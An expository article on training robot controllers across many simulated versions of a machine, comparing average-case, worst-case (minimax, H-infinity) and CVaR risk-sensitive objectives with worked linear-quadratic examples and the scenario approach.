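# Worst-case, average-case and risk-sensitive training over families of simulated dynamics

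## What does it mean to train a controller on many simulated versions of a machine?

Engineers often train controllers for robots and vehicles in simulation, where practice is cheap, fast and harmless to the hardware. A simulator needs values for the machine's mass, friction, motor strength and delays, and nobody knows these exactly. Many designers therefore train one controller on many simulated versions of the machine, each with somewhat different values, in the hope that it will also work on the real one. They must then decide how to judge the controller's performance across the whole collection. Domain randomization, a common choice in robot learning, optimises the average result. Robust control, a branch of control theory, guards against the worst result. Risk-sensitive methods are a compromise that optimises the average over only the worst fraction of results.

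### A hopper with an uncertain mass

For example, *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a training method of the same name, used a simulated two-dimensional hopping robot with four body parts and three joints. The robot's controller receives twelve numbers that describe joint positions and velocities, and sets the torques at the joints. The reward at each time step is the robot's forward speed plus a bonus of 1 for being upright, minus a small penalty for effort. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso drops too low or pitches too far.

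The researchers trained three controllers, each on a single torso mass (3, 6 and 9 in the simulator's units), and tested them on other masses. Even a slightly different mass made the hopper fall as it moved forward, and none of the controllers worked across the whole range. A total reward above 2,500 corresponds roughly to a full run without a fall, and up to 1,000 of that is the bonus for staying upright. A hopper that falls after 100 steps loses nine tenths of the bonus and all the reward it would still have earned for speed, so a small change in mass can eliminate most of the score.

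Friction has a similar effect. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), ordinary controllers for several benchmark tasks, including a hopper, lost a good deal of reward when the test friction differed from the training friction. *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation* (2018) provides some evidence from a real robot, which moves an object without grasping it. A controller trained with the wrong object mass did poorly, while one trained on an ensemble of models did nearly as well on the robot as one trained with the measured mass. The experiment covered only one task and one uncertain number, but it shows that the failure also occurs outside simulation.

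### How training finds a policy, and why the policy can fail nearby

A policy, or controller, is the rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does, and is written π. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The algorithm runs the current policy, adds up the reward from each run to get the return, and changes the policy so that the return tends to rise.

Policy-gradient methods make these changes in small steps. For a policy with adjustable weights θ, Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the direction of each step as

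∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, Gₜ is the return from time t onward, the gradients are with respect to θ, and the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The step raises the probability of actions that high returns followed. It needs only sampled runs, with no derivative of the simulator, but an estimate from a limited number of runs can be very noisy.

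This procedure favours any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that earns reward only there. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues describe this as overfitting to features that do not occur in the real world. For the hopper, the relevant feature is the simulator's exact relation between a torque and the motion it causes. A heavier torso accelerates less under the same push, so the foot lands at a different moment, with the body at a different angle. The policy then has to act in states that were rare in training.

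A feedback loop is stable if the machine settles back after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. One equation is enough to see how a wrong model can turn the one into the other. Let x be the machine's deviation from where it should be, u the control input, and

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ, with the policy uₜ = −k·xₜ.

Each step multiplies the deviation by a − bk, and the loop is stable exactly when that factor lies between −1 and 1. If a = 3, an uncorrected deviation triples at each step. A designer who believes that b = 1 can set k = 3, which would remove the deviation in a single step if b were 1. If the true b is 1.4, the factor is −1.2, so the deviation changes sign and grows by a fifth at each step. With k = 3 the loop is stable only for b between 2/3 and 4/3. Changing k moves this interval, but its upper end is always (a + 1)/(a − 1) times its lower end. For a = 3 that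 ratio is 2, so no choice of k stabilises both b = 0.6 and b = 1.4. A collection of models can therefore vary too widely for any single policy of this form to stabilise them all.

Dahleh and Verghese write in *Robust Stability in SISO Systems* that one important reason to use feedback is that mathematical models are almost never perfect, and a well-designed feedback controller reduces the effects of their errors on the machine's behaviour. Mikael Johansson's lecture slides on control theory distinguish two requirements for a feedback loop. Robust stability means that the loop is stable for every model under consideration. Robust performance means that it also meets its specifications for every one of them, which is much harder to achieve.

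### Returns, distributions and sets

Write ξ for the simulator parameters, the physical quantities that pick out one simulated version of the machine. For the hopper ξ might be a pair, torso mass and ground friction. All the versions that result from varying ξ make up a family of dynamics. The performance of policy π on model ξ is its expected return,

J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the expectation runs over everything random within a run on that one model. With γ = 1 and a fixed number of steps this is the plain expected total.

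Designers maximise returns, while control theorists more often minimise the cost, which is the sum of penalties. Because cost = −return, the worst model is the one with the lowest return or the highest cost, and the worst tenth of outcomes is the lower tail of the returns or the upper tail of the costs.

A designer can describe the models of interest with a training distribution or an uncertainty set. A training distribution P assigns probabilities to values of ξ, and its support is the set of values that training can draw. In their fuller hopper experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew torso mass around a mean of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, between limits of 3 and 9, and friction around a mean of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, between limits of 1.5 and 2.5. They also varied joint damping and joint inertia. An uncertainty set U contains the models that the designer wants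 to guard against, without assigning them probabilities. It is often built around a nominal model, which Schuster (2023) defines in his lecture slides as the model with no uncertainty.

The same limits can define both U and P. Suppose U contains every combination of a mass from 3 to 9 and a friction from 1.5 to 2.5. U then makes no distinction between a heavy hopper on slippery ground and one in the middle of both ranges. Under P, if the draws are independent and follow normal curves cut off at those limits, a mass above 8 together with a friction below 1.7 turns up in fewer than one run in a hundred. A designer who averages over P will barely notice that corner, while one who guards against the worst case in U may end up designing for it. The designer often sets these ranges by hand, and the robustness of the policy depends heavily on them.

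### Noise, unknown constants and drift

Three kinds of variation can make one run differ from another, and discussions of robustness often run them together.

Noise changes from step to step within a run. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wheeled or legged robot that meets debris and small changes in the surface. Such effects are part of a single model ξ, and the expectation in J(π, ξ) already averages over them.

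A fixed but unknown parameter behaves quite differently. The torso has one mass for the whole run, and for every later run on the same robot; the designer just doesn't know it. Training imitates this by drawing ξ at the start of a run and holding it constant until the end. If R is the discounted return of a single run, its variance splits accordingly:

Var(R) = E[ Var(R | ξ) ] + Var( J(π, ξ) ).

E[Var(R | ξ)] comes from noise, which the owner of one robot can average out by running the robot many times. Var(J(π, ξ)) comes from the parameter and doesn't shrink with repetition, because a robot with a heavy torso has that torso on every run. A policy with memory can sometimes work out a constant parameter from the machine's first responses. The hopper policies could not do this, and Rajeswaran and colleagues required them to perform well without knowing ξ.

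Drift is a change in the parameter while the machine runs. Simulators rarely include batteries, which are one source of drift. Motor torque scales with battery voltage, as Aljalbout and colleagues explain, and the voltage drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age, so a robot can lose strength in the middle of a fast movement. Wear is slower, so a worn joint acts as an unknown constant within one run, but the value of that constant will be different next month. Training only with constant parameters does not prepare the policy for fast drift, even if the training distribution covers every value that the parameter passes through, because a feedback loop can be stable at each fixed value and still become unstable while the value changes.

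Muratore and colleagues report that designers most commonly redraw parameters once per run, but add that this approach lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing at every step would greatly increase the variance of the results and can produce unphysical behavior. In their example, the cubes in a stack change size while their positions stay fixed, so the cubes lose contact or overlap, and the stack moves for no physical reason. Some designers instead apply random forces at every step, which adds noise and is different from training on unknown constants. It also matters whether training reuses the same models. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) notes that domain randomization typically samples new parameters for each run, while some earlier methods fixed a set of models at the outset.

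### Wrong values and missing physics

The difference between the simulated and the real machine is the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, which for a given policy is

| J(π, simulation) − J(π, reality) |.

The reality gap is the difference between the two environments in how they move and what the sensors register. The performance gap is the difference in a policy's score, which can be small even when the reality gap is large if the policy tolerates the differences. The survey then says that transfer aims to make the performance gap small. Taken literally, that can't be enough, since a policy that falls over at once in both environments has almost no gap. The designer wants a high return on the real machine, and a small gap is useful because it makes the simulated score a reliable forecast of that return.

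A simulator can have the wrong parameter values or the wrong structure. If the real hopper behaves exactly like the simulated one at some mass and friction, but the designer has the wrong values, the error lies inside the family because some ξ reproduces the real machine, and training can in principle include that ξ. Control theorists call this parametric uncertainty. If the real leg bends but the simulator models only rigid parts, no value of mass or friction reproduces the machine, and the error lies outside the family. Caltech's *Robust Performance*, a textbook chapter summary, uses the term "unmodelled dynamics" for behaviour that the model leaves out. *World Models* (2026) points out that randomization is limited because it varies parameters within a physics engine whose structural assumptions, such as rigid contact, may not match reality.

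Whether an effect is missing physics or a parameter in ξ depends on the simulator. Lee explains that in many simulators, physics advances only after the policy has returned an action, so the action takes effect with no delay, while a real robot keeps moving during sensing, computation and communication. Delay is missing physics in such a simulator, but once the designer adds a delay setting, it becomes another parameter in ξ that training can vary.

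Authors do not always use "unmodelled" in this sense. Rajeswaran and colleagues apply it to a test in which they changed the torso mass after holding it at 6 throughout training. Their simulator could represent the new masses, but the training distribution did not include them. Robustness to masses left out of training is useful, but it is weak evidence that a controller can handle effects the simulator cannot represent, such as a leg that bends.

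An uncertainty set can also include models that differ from the simulator in more than their parameter values. In one construction from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, the set contains models of arbitrarily high order (with any number of internal state variables), and the controller must work for all of them. This covers some behaviour that the designer did not model explicitly. The drawback, according to the lecture notes, is that such a set greatly overestimates the range of machines that matter if only a few parameter values are uncertain.

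### The three objectives

The average-case objective is the highest expected return over models drawn from the training distribution:

maximise over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P.

The worst-case objective, also called minimax, is the highest return on whichever model in the uncertainty set is least favourable to the policy:

maximise over π: min J(π, ξ), with the minimum over all ξ in U.

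The risk-sensitive objective is the highest average return over the worst fraction ε of models, a quantity called conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level ε:

maximise over π: E[ J(π, ξ) | J(π, ξ) ≤ q ], with ξ drawn from P.

Here q is the return that a fraction ε of the drawn models fail to exceed, assuming returns vary continuously across models. With ε = 0.1, the setting used for the best-known EPOpt policies, the objective includes only the worst tenth of models. With ε = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst case over the support of P. Because q depends on the policy, the models in the worst tenth can change during training.

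## Which controller does each objective choose, and what does it give up?

The three objectives can lead to different controllers even when the designer sets only one number and only one other is uncertain. This section shows how, using a linear system with quadratic penalties. Its cost has an exact formula, so any difference between the controllers comes from the objectives, not from a training algorithm failing to find the best policy. The definitions below use cost instead of return.

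### The objectives in terms of cost

Let C(π, ξ) be the expected cost of policy π on model ξ. The average-case designer minimises E[ C(π, ξ) ] with ξ drawn from P, and the worst-case designer minimises sup C(π, ξ) over ξ in U.

The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that no cost in the set exceeds. It equals the maximum if some model attains it and is infinite if the costs have no upper limit.

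The risk-sensitive designer minimises the average over the upper tail,

CVaR(π) = E[ C(π, ξ) | C(π, ξ) ≥ q ],

where q is now the cost that a fraction ε of the models exceed. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, explains what to do when costs come in lumps, as they do with a finite sample of models. The worst fifth of eight models, for example, is 1.6 models. The right average gives the worst model a weight of 1 and the second worst a weight of 0.6, and divides the total by 1.6.

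CVaR changes continuously from the ordinary average at ε = 1 to the supremum as ε approaches 0 (excluding models with probability zero under P), so adjusting ε moves the objective between the other two. Rajeswaran and colleagues used ε this way in EPOpt, where they describe CVaR as a softer version of robust control's worst-case objective. According to Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, such measures began in financial engineering and have since spread to nearly all areas of engineering.

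### A form of CVaR that is easier to optimise

The tail average is awkward to minimise directly, because q moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, got around this in a paper about investment portfolios. They replaced q with a free variable c and showed that

CVaR(π) = min over c of { c + (1/ε) · E[ max(0, C(π, ξ) − c) ] }.

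Raising c by a small amount δ increases the first term by δ and decreases the second by δ/ε times the probability that the cost exceeds c. The two changes cancel when that probability is ε, so the best c is q. With c = q, the expectation equals ε times the average excess over q among the worst models. Dividing by ε and adding q gives the average cost of those models, which is the tail average.

The designer can now minimise over π and c together, without working out q first, and the best c comes out as a by-product. With M sampled models the expression becomes

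c + (1/(εM)) · Σ max(0, C(π, ξₖ) − c),

which needs only the cost of the policy on each model. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions of this lumpy kind. For returns, the equivalent is to maximise c − (1/ε) · E[ max(0, c − J(π, ξ)) ]. In both of their papers the level is the fraction left out of the tail, so a level of 0.8 there is ε = 0.2 here.

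Minimising over π and c together always gives the right answer in principle, but the minimum can be hard to find. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the joint problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, if the cost is convex in the quantities the designer chooses. This condition holds for a portfolio, whose loss is linear in its holdings, but generally fails for the weights of a neural network. It can fail even for a linear controller. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) describes the choice of a feedback gain as a nonconvex problem.

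### One gain and one uncertain number

The standard problem of controlling a linear system at the least quadratic cost is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. In its one-dimensional form,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with the policy u(t) = −g·x(t).

This is the earlier one-equation machine with b = 1 and added random noise w of variance 1. The designer chooses the gain, now written g. The penalty at each step is x² + 1000u², which weights control effort heavily.

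*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this system with a true value of a = 1.05 to show how little error a design can tolerate. Suppose the designer estimates a = 1.01 and treats the estimate as exact, an approach known as certainty equivalence. The best gain for that estimate is 0.0424. Each step on the real machine then multiplies the deviation by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so the loop is unstable. An error of less than 4% in a is enough to destabilize it because the heavy penalty on control effort pushes the designer towards the smallest gain that stabilizes the estimated system.

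Now suppose the designer knows only that a lies between 0.9 and 1.2. The uncertainty set U is that interval, and the training distribution P is uniform over it.

The long-run cost per step follows from the variance of x. Each step multiplies the old variance by (a − g)² and adds 1 for the noise, so the variance v settles where v = (a − g)²v + 1. The effort penalty is 1000g²x², and the cost is therefore

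C(g, a) = (1 + 1000g²) / (1 − (a − g)²), if |a − g| is below 1,

and infinite otherwise. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie give the matrix version of this formula for machines with many state variables. They also restrict the average-case designer to jointly stabilising gains, meaning gains that stabilise every model in the support of P. In this example those are the gains between 0.2 and 1.9.

A larger gain has two effects. It increases the numerator, because the controller spends more effort, and over the range that matters here it also moves a − g away from 1, where the cost becomes infinite. For any g below 0.9 the cost rises with a, so the worst model is a = 1.2 and the worst fifth of models runs from 1.14 to 1.2. The minimax design is then just the best design for a = 1.2. The average cost is an integral with a closed form,

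(1 + 1000g²) · [ artanh(1.2 − g) − artanh(0.9 − g) ] / 0.3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For the worst fifth, 1.14 replaces 0.9 and 0.06 replaces 0.3. In one dimension the cost is convex in g, so each objective has a single minimum. The table gives the results, with costs calculated before rounding the gains.

| Design | Gain g | Average cost | Average over worst fifth | Worst cost | Cost at a = 1.05 |
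|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a = 1.05 alone | 0.106 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 112 |
| Average case | 0.252 | 224 | 429 | 635 | 178 |
| CVaR, ε = 0.2 | 0.324 | 248 | 377 | 456 | 224 |
| Minimax | 0.369 | 274 | 385 | 443 | 255 |

The controller designed for a = 1.05 alone has by far the lowest cost when a = 1.05, but it is unstable for every a above 1.106, which is 31% of the range, so its average cost is infinite. Fujinami and colleagues point out that the average is infinite whenever a controller fails to stabilise a set of models that has positive probability. Even minimising the average cost therefore forces the designer to more than double the gain, and raises the cost at a = 1.05 by 58%.

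Compared with the average-case design, the minimax design lowers the worst cost by 192 and raises the average cost by 50. The CVaR design achieves 94% of that reduction with 48% of the increase. Moving from CVaR to minimax lowers the worst cost by only 12 more and raises the average by another 26. It also slightly raises the average cost over the worst fifth of models, because the improvement at the very top of the range doesn't make up for the extra effort lower down.

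Other values of ε give gains in between. With ε = 0.5 the best gain is about 0.282, and with ε = 0.05 it is about 0.356.

### Why CVaR looks so good in this example

Part of the explanation is how the cost grows near instability. Under the average-case design, the model with a = 1.2 multiplies its deviation by 0.948 at each step, which leaves a margin of 0.052 before the loop becomes unstable. When the margin is this small, halving it roughly doubles that model's cost. The average cost over the whole range grows only logarithmically as the margin shrinks, because few of the models are that close to instability. An average-case designer therefore has little reason to avoid a small margin. The CVaR design raises the margin from 0.052 to 0.124, and the worst cost drops sharply.

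The same model, a = 1.2, is also the worst one for all of these gains, so the worst cost is a smooth curve in g with a flat bottom at 0.369. Moving a short way back from the bottom barely changes the worst cost, while the average falls at a steady rate. In many problems, the worst model changes with the policy, and the minimax design is at a corner where two models are equally bad. Moving away from a corner usually raises the cost under one of them immediately, so a compromise gives up more protection.

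The three objectives choose different values of g partly because the cost penalizes effort. Protecting against a high a requires effort that is wasted when a is low. Without the penalty, all three would choose g = 1.05, the middle of the range, and the cost would not exceed 1.03 on any model.

The hard limit at 1.2 is also an assumption. If a followed a normal distribution with no cut-off, every gain would leave some chance of instability, so both the average and CVaR would be infinite. A narrower range would change all three gains.

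Average-case design is also more cautious in the linear example than in most robot learning, because the average cost is infinite if the controller leaves even a small share of the models unstable. A hopper that falls loses only the reward for the rest of the run, so an average-case policy can let some rare models fail if this slightly raises the reward on common ones. The linear example shows that a tail average can be a good compromise, but the 94% and 48% figures are specific to this system and this range.

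### What each objective leaves out

Minimising the average cost ignores how costs are spread across models. A controller with a cost of 224 on every model has the same average as one with a cost of 112 on four fifths of them and 672 on the rest. The average limits the worst model's cost only loosely. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* that no model in a sample can have a cost greater than the average multiplied by the number of models. With a hundred models, the cost on one of them could be a hundred times the average.

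Whether this matters depends on who bears the losses. Rockafellar considers expectations suitable mainly for long-range operation, where ups and downs can safely average out. A company that runs thousands of machines, each with a different a, may be in that position, but the owner of a single machine with one fixed a is not.

An obvious repair is to minimise the average cost plus its standard deviation, but Rockafellar shows that this measure can rank a better outcome below a worse one. Suppose one controller has a cost of 200 on every model, and another has a cost of 100 on a tenth of the models and 200 on the rest. The second has an average of 190 and a standard deviation of 30, so it scores 220 against 200 for the first, and the designer would reject it because its cost is lower on some models. CVaR avoids this problem because a controller whose cost is no higher than another's on every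 model also has a CVaR that is no higher.

Minimax doesn't take probabilities into account. The minimax gain in the example is 0.369 whether a = 1.2 is as likely as any other value or values near 1.2 occur in one machine in a million. Minimax also compares controllers only by their worst cost, so two that tie at a = 1.2 count as equally good even if one has a much lower cost everywhere else. The advantage is that the designer doesn't have to supply a distribution, which is often guesswork. However, the designer still has to guess where the edge of U lies, and in this example that edge determines the whole design. A variant called minimax regret instead minimizes the largest gap between a controller's cost and the best cost achievable on each model.

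CVaR does not depend on how far returns rise above the cut-off q, or how far costs fall below it. For the CVaR design in the table, the cut-off is a cost of 317, and the average cost over the better four fifths of models is 216. If the cost were 317 on all of those models, the CVaR would still be 377, but the average cost over the whole family would rise from 248 to 329. A designer who cares about ordinary performance therefore has to check it separately or add the average to the objective. Rockafellar notes that weighted combinations of such measures keep their good mathematical properties, so a mixture of the average and CVaR is a legitimate choice.

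CVaR also depends on P, because P determines which models make up the worst fifth and how much each one counts. It offers some protection against errors in P, since it equals the worst average over certain reweightings of P. However, a model that P can never produce has no effect on it.

A designer could minimise the cut-off q, known in finance as the value at risk, instead of the average beyond it, but this ignores how bad the outcomes beyond q are. In the example, minimising the cost that only the worst two fifths of models exceed gives a gain of 0.159, and three fifths of the models then have a cost of at most 173. But the loop is unstable for every a above 1.159, which is 14% of the range. Minimising CVaR with ε = 0.4 would never give that gain, because the unstable models would make the tail average infinite.

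## How does classical robust control handle the worst case?

The minimax designer in the linear example guarded against one uncertain number with known limits. Classical robust control also covers machines with many state variables, noisy sensors and modelling errors that can't be described by a single number. A 1978 result about controllers that are optimal on average shows why engineers needed robust control.

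### Optimal for average noise, with no guaranteed margin

Linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG, extends LQR to machines with noisy sensors. A Kalman filter estimates the machine's state from the measurements and a model, and an LQR gain turns the estimate into a control input. If the model is exact, this controller minimises the expected quadratic cost when random noise with known statistics disturbs the machine and corrupts the measurements.

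The gain margin is the factor by which the real strength of the control input can differ from its modelled strength before the loop becomes unstable. In continuous time, an LQR controller that observes the full state is guaranteed to tolerate an input only half as strong as the model assumes. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that LQG controllers, which estimate the state from noisy measurements, have no guaranteed margins.

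His proof is a counterexample with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

Here y is the measurement, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and w is noise of intensity σ that disturbs the machine. The penalty is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller multiplies both estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q). Its filter corrects both estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements.

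Suppose the real input is m times as strong as the model assumes, while the filter still uses m = 1. The loop can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. The constant coefficient is

1 + (1 − m)·d·f,

so m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, the loop becomes unstable if the input is 5.6% too strong. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. Another coefficient sets a lower limit on m, which also approaches 1 as q and σ grow.

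The filter is the weak point because it uses the model to predict the effect of each input. When an input has a stronger effect than the model predicts, the estimate is wrong, and a high gain turns that error into another wrong input. The margin shrinks as the penalty on effort falls or the assumed disturbance grows. Doyle remarked that designers had often seen both changes as informal ways to make a controller less sensitive.

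Even the LQR guarantee covers only errors in the strength of the input. In the earlier example, the controller designed for a = 1.01 keeps the loop stable if the input has a quarter of its modelled strength, but not if a is 1.05. A designer therefore has to specify which errors matter and check the loop against them.

### The disturbance as an opponent

H-infinity (H∞) control makes no assumption about the statistics of the disturbance w. Let z collect everything the designer wants to keep small, such as deviations and weighted control effort, and let the energy of a signal be the sum of its squares over time. The designer picks a number γ and looks for a stabilising controller that satisfies

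energy of z < γ² × energy of w

for every nonzero disturbance of finite energy, starting from rest. The H∞ norm of the loop is the lowest γ for which the bound holds, allowing equality. In a linear system it equals the greatest amplification at any single frequency, so the worst disturbance is close to a steady oscillation at that frequency.

Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, describe the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses the disturbance w to maximise the energy of z minus γ² times the energy of w, and the other chooses the control input u to minimise it. A lower γ reduces the penalty on the first player for using large disturbances. Adversarial training of neural-network policies derives from this game.

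The one-dimensional machine from the last section shows how to solve the game. The model is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with a = 1.05, and z consists of x and √1000·u, so its energy is again the sum of x² + 1000u². Suppose the value of the game from state x onward is P·x², where P is still to be found.

Let s = ax + u be the next state without a disturbance. The opponent maximises P(s + w)² − γ²w². If P is below γ², the best choice is w = P·s/(γ² − P). If P is above γ², a larger disturbance always gains more than it costs, and the game has no finite value. The designer then chooses u with this response in mind. The calculation gives u = −g·x, with

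P = 1 + a² / (1/P + 1/1000 − 1/γ²) and g = a / (1 + 1000(1/P − 1/γ²)).

The equation for P is a Riccati equation, the same type that gives the LQR solution. The term 1/1000 reflects how lightly the designer's actions are penalized, and −1/γ² how lightly the opponent's are. As γ grows, the second term goes to zero and the result approaches ordinary LQR. Doyle and colleagues show that for larger systems, too, the standard H∞ controller approaches the average-case one as γ grows.

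| γ requested | Gain g | H∞ norm achieved | Average cost at a = 1.05 | Stable for a below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (LQR) | 0.106 | 62.4 | 112 | 1.106 |
| 50 | 0.171 | 45.4 | 133 | 1.171 |
| 40 | 0.269 | 39.1 | 188 | 1.269 |
| 35 | 0.541 | 34.9 | 396 | 1.541 |
| 33.2 (limit) | 1.050 | 33.2 | 1,104 | 2.050 |

Reducing the norm from 62.4 to 45.4 worsens average performance by 19%. The last reduction, from 34.9 to 33.2, nearly triples the average cost. No controller achieves a norm below 33.2, and designers rarely have reason to reach that limit.

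When the controller has only noisy measurements, a second Riccati equation governs the estimator, which, unlike LQG's, allows for the worst disturbance and not just average noise. Doyle and colleagues prove that a controller meeting the bound exists exactly when both Riccati equations have suitable solutions and those solutions satisfy a further condition that links them. The best γ has no explicit formula, so software searches for it by testing one value after another.

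### From disturbances to wrong models

For γ = 40, the opponent's best disturbance in the example is w = 0.168x. Adding 0.168x at every step has the same effect as raising a from 1.05 to 1.218. A controller that protects against disturbances therefore also protects against some errors in the model.

Suppose the real machine has a different a and an input of strength b instead of 1. The difference from the model is

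w = (a − 1.05)x + (b − 1)u,

which the designer can treat as a disturbance that the machine itself generates. If this w always has less than 1/γ² of the energy in z, the feedback between them cannot sustain itself and the loop is stable. Engineers call this the small-gain argument. For the example, it guarantees stability whenever

(a − 1.05)² + (b − 1)²/1000 < 1/γ².

With γ = 40, the guarantee covers values of b down to 0.21 if a is correct, which is close to the true limit of 0.19. It also holds if a and b change at every step, so it covers the fast drift that training with constant parameters misses. However, if b is correct, the guarantee covers only values of a from 1.025 to 1.075, although the loop is stable for any constant a up to 1.269.

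Structured uncertainty lists a machine's uncertain parts separately, such as a motor constant, a joint's friction and the bending of an arm, and sets a limit on the error in each. Plain H∞ control combines these errors into one large block and so also guards against interactions that cannot occur. The structured singular value, μ, is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest combination of listed errors that destabilises the loop, measured relative to their limits. If μ is below 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable for every combination within those limits. The designer can include a performance requirement in the same test. μ-synthesis searches for a controller with a low μ. Calculating μ exactly is generally intractable, so software minimises an upper bound on it by alternating between an H∞ design and a rescaling of the signals. The search may miss the best controller, but an upper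 bound below 1 still certifies the one it finds. The certificate applies to linear models whose errors fit the listed structure, which excludes a strongly nonlinear machine such as a hopper that strikes the ground.

### An exponential cost between the average and the worst case

Control theory has had a risk-sensitive objective since Jacobson's work in 1973, which Whittle developed further in 1981. If G is the total quadratic cost of a run, the designer minimises

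(2/θ) · log E[ exp(θG/2) ],

where θ sets the aversion to risk. The exponential gives expensive runs extra weight. For small θ the expression is approximately

E[G] + (θ/4) · Var(G).

*Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) explains that a positive risk-sensitivity parameter penalises variance, a negative one rewards it, and the objective approaches the ordinary average as the parameter approaches zero.

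The approximation weakens as θ grows, because the exponential then also penalises features of the distribution other than its mean and variance. *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR and Its Application to Mean-Variance Optimal Control* (2026) gives an example in which controllers designed for the exponential cost were strictly worse on the mean-variance criterion than controllers designed for it directly. However, the exponential cost never ranks a controller above one that costs less in every outcome, a fault that Rockafellar found in the average plus standard deviation.

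The link with H∞ control comes from the shape of Gaussian noise. In the one-dimensional example, the probability density of w falls as exp(−w²/2), while the exponential cost of the next state grows as exp(θP(s + w)²/2). Their product is largest at the w that maximises

P(s + w)² − w²/θ.

Because all the terms are quadratic, averaging over the noise gives the same controller as playing against the opponent with γ² = 1/θ. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) proves this equivalence for linear systems with many state variables over a fixed number of steps. A designer who sets θ = 1/1600 gets the controller in the γ = 40 row of the table.

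The exponential cost can also be infinite if θP reaches 1, because the cost then grows at least as fast as the probability of large disturbances falls. The LQR controller has the lowest average cost in the table, but its norm of 62.4 exceeds 40, so its exponential cost is infinite when θ = 1/1600. For θ above about 0.0009, every policy has an infinite exponential cost. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that the cost becomes infinite in general when the risk parameter is too large.

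Many controllers can satisfy the same H∞ bound. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that for steady-state control, the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is also the optimal risk-sensitive controller.

The expectation in the exponential cost is over noise within one known model, whereas the CVaR in the last section is over models. The exponential cost therefore accounts only for the variance that comes from noise, and it protects against wrong parameters only indirectly, through the H∞ bound. A designer could include a distribution over the parameter *a* in the same exponential, but the Riccati solution would no longer apply.

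### Drawing machines at random

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* that control theorists had proposed averaging over uncertain systems before domain randomization appeared in robot learning, under names such as "stochastic robust control" and "average robust control".

In their work on stochastic robustness, Stengel and Ray (1991) treat uncertain parameters as random variables and estimate the probability that a given controller fails. They draw many machines at random, test the controller on each and count the failures. In the earlier example, the controller designed for a = 1.05 was unstable on 31% of the range from 0.9 to 1.2. Testing it on 1,000 random values of a would estimate that share with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The error would be the same with fifty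 uncertain parameters, whereas a grid of ten values for each would need 10⁵⁰ tests.

Designing a controller from samples is harder than testing a finished one, because the designer can fit the controller too closely to the sampled machines. Vidyasagar (2001) used statistical learning theory to bound this error for all candidate controllers at once. The method does not require a convex problem, but the number of samples it needs depends on how much the candidates' patterns of failure can vary. That variety can be infinite even with few design variables, and the theory then gives no bound.

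The scenario approach avoids this difficulty for convex problems. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, replace an infinite family of constraints with a finite random sample. To apply it to a minimax problem, the designer

- draws N models from P,
- introduces a number h as a limit on the cost, and
- finds the controller with the lowest h for which the cost is at most h on every sampled model.

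The controller is therefore optimal for the worst of the N models, not for their average. The question is how often a new model will exceed h. Suppose the designer wants this to happen with probability at most ε, and accepts a small probability β of drawing a misleading sample. According to Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, it is enough to draw

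N ≥ (2/ε) · ( ln(1/β) + d )

models, where d is the number of optimisation variables, including h.

For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the calculation is 40 × (13.82 + 10) = 952.6, so 953 models are enough. Campi and colleagues also give a sharper condition, based on the binomial distribution, that reduces the number to 643. An older bound from *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004) requires 2,049. With the simple formula, reducing β to 10⁻¹² adds only 553 models, but reducing ε to 0.005 multiplies the total by ten.

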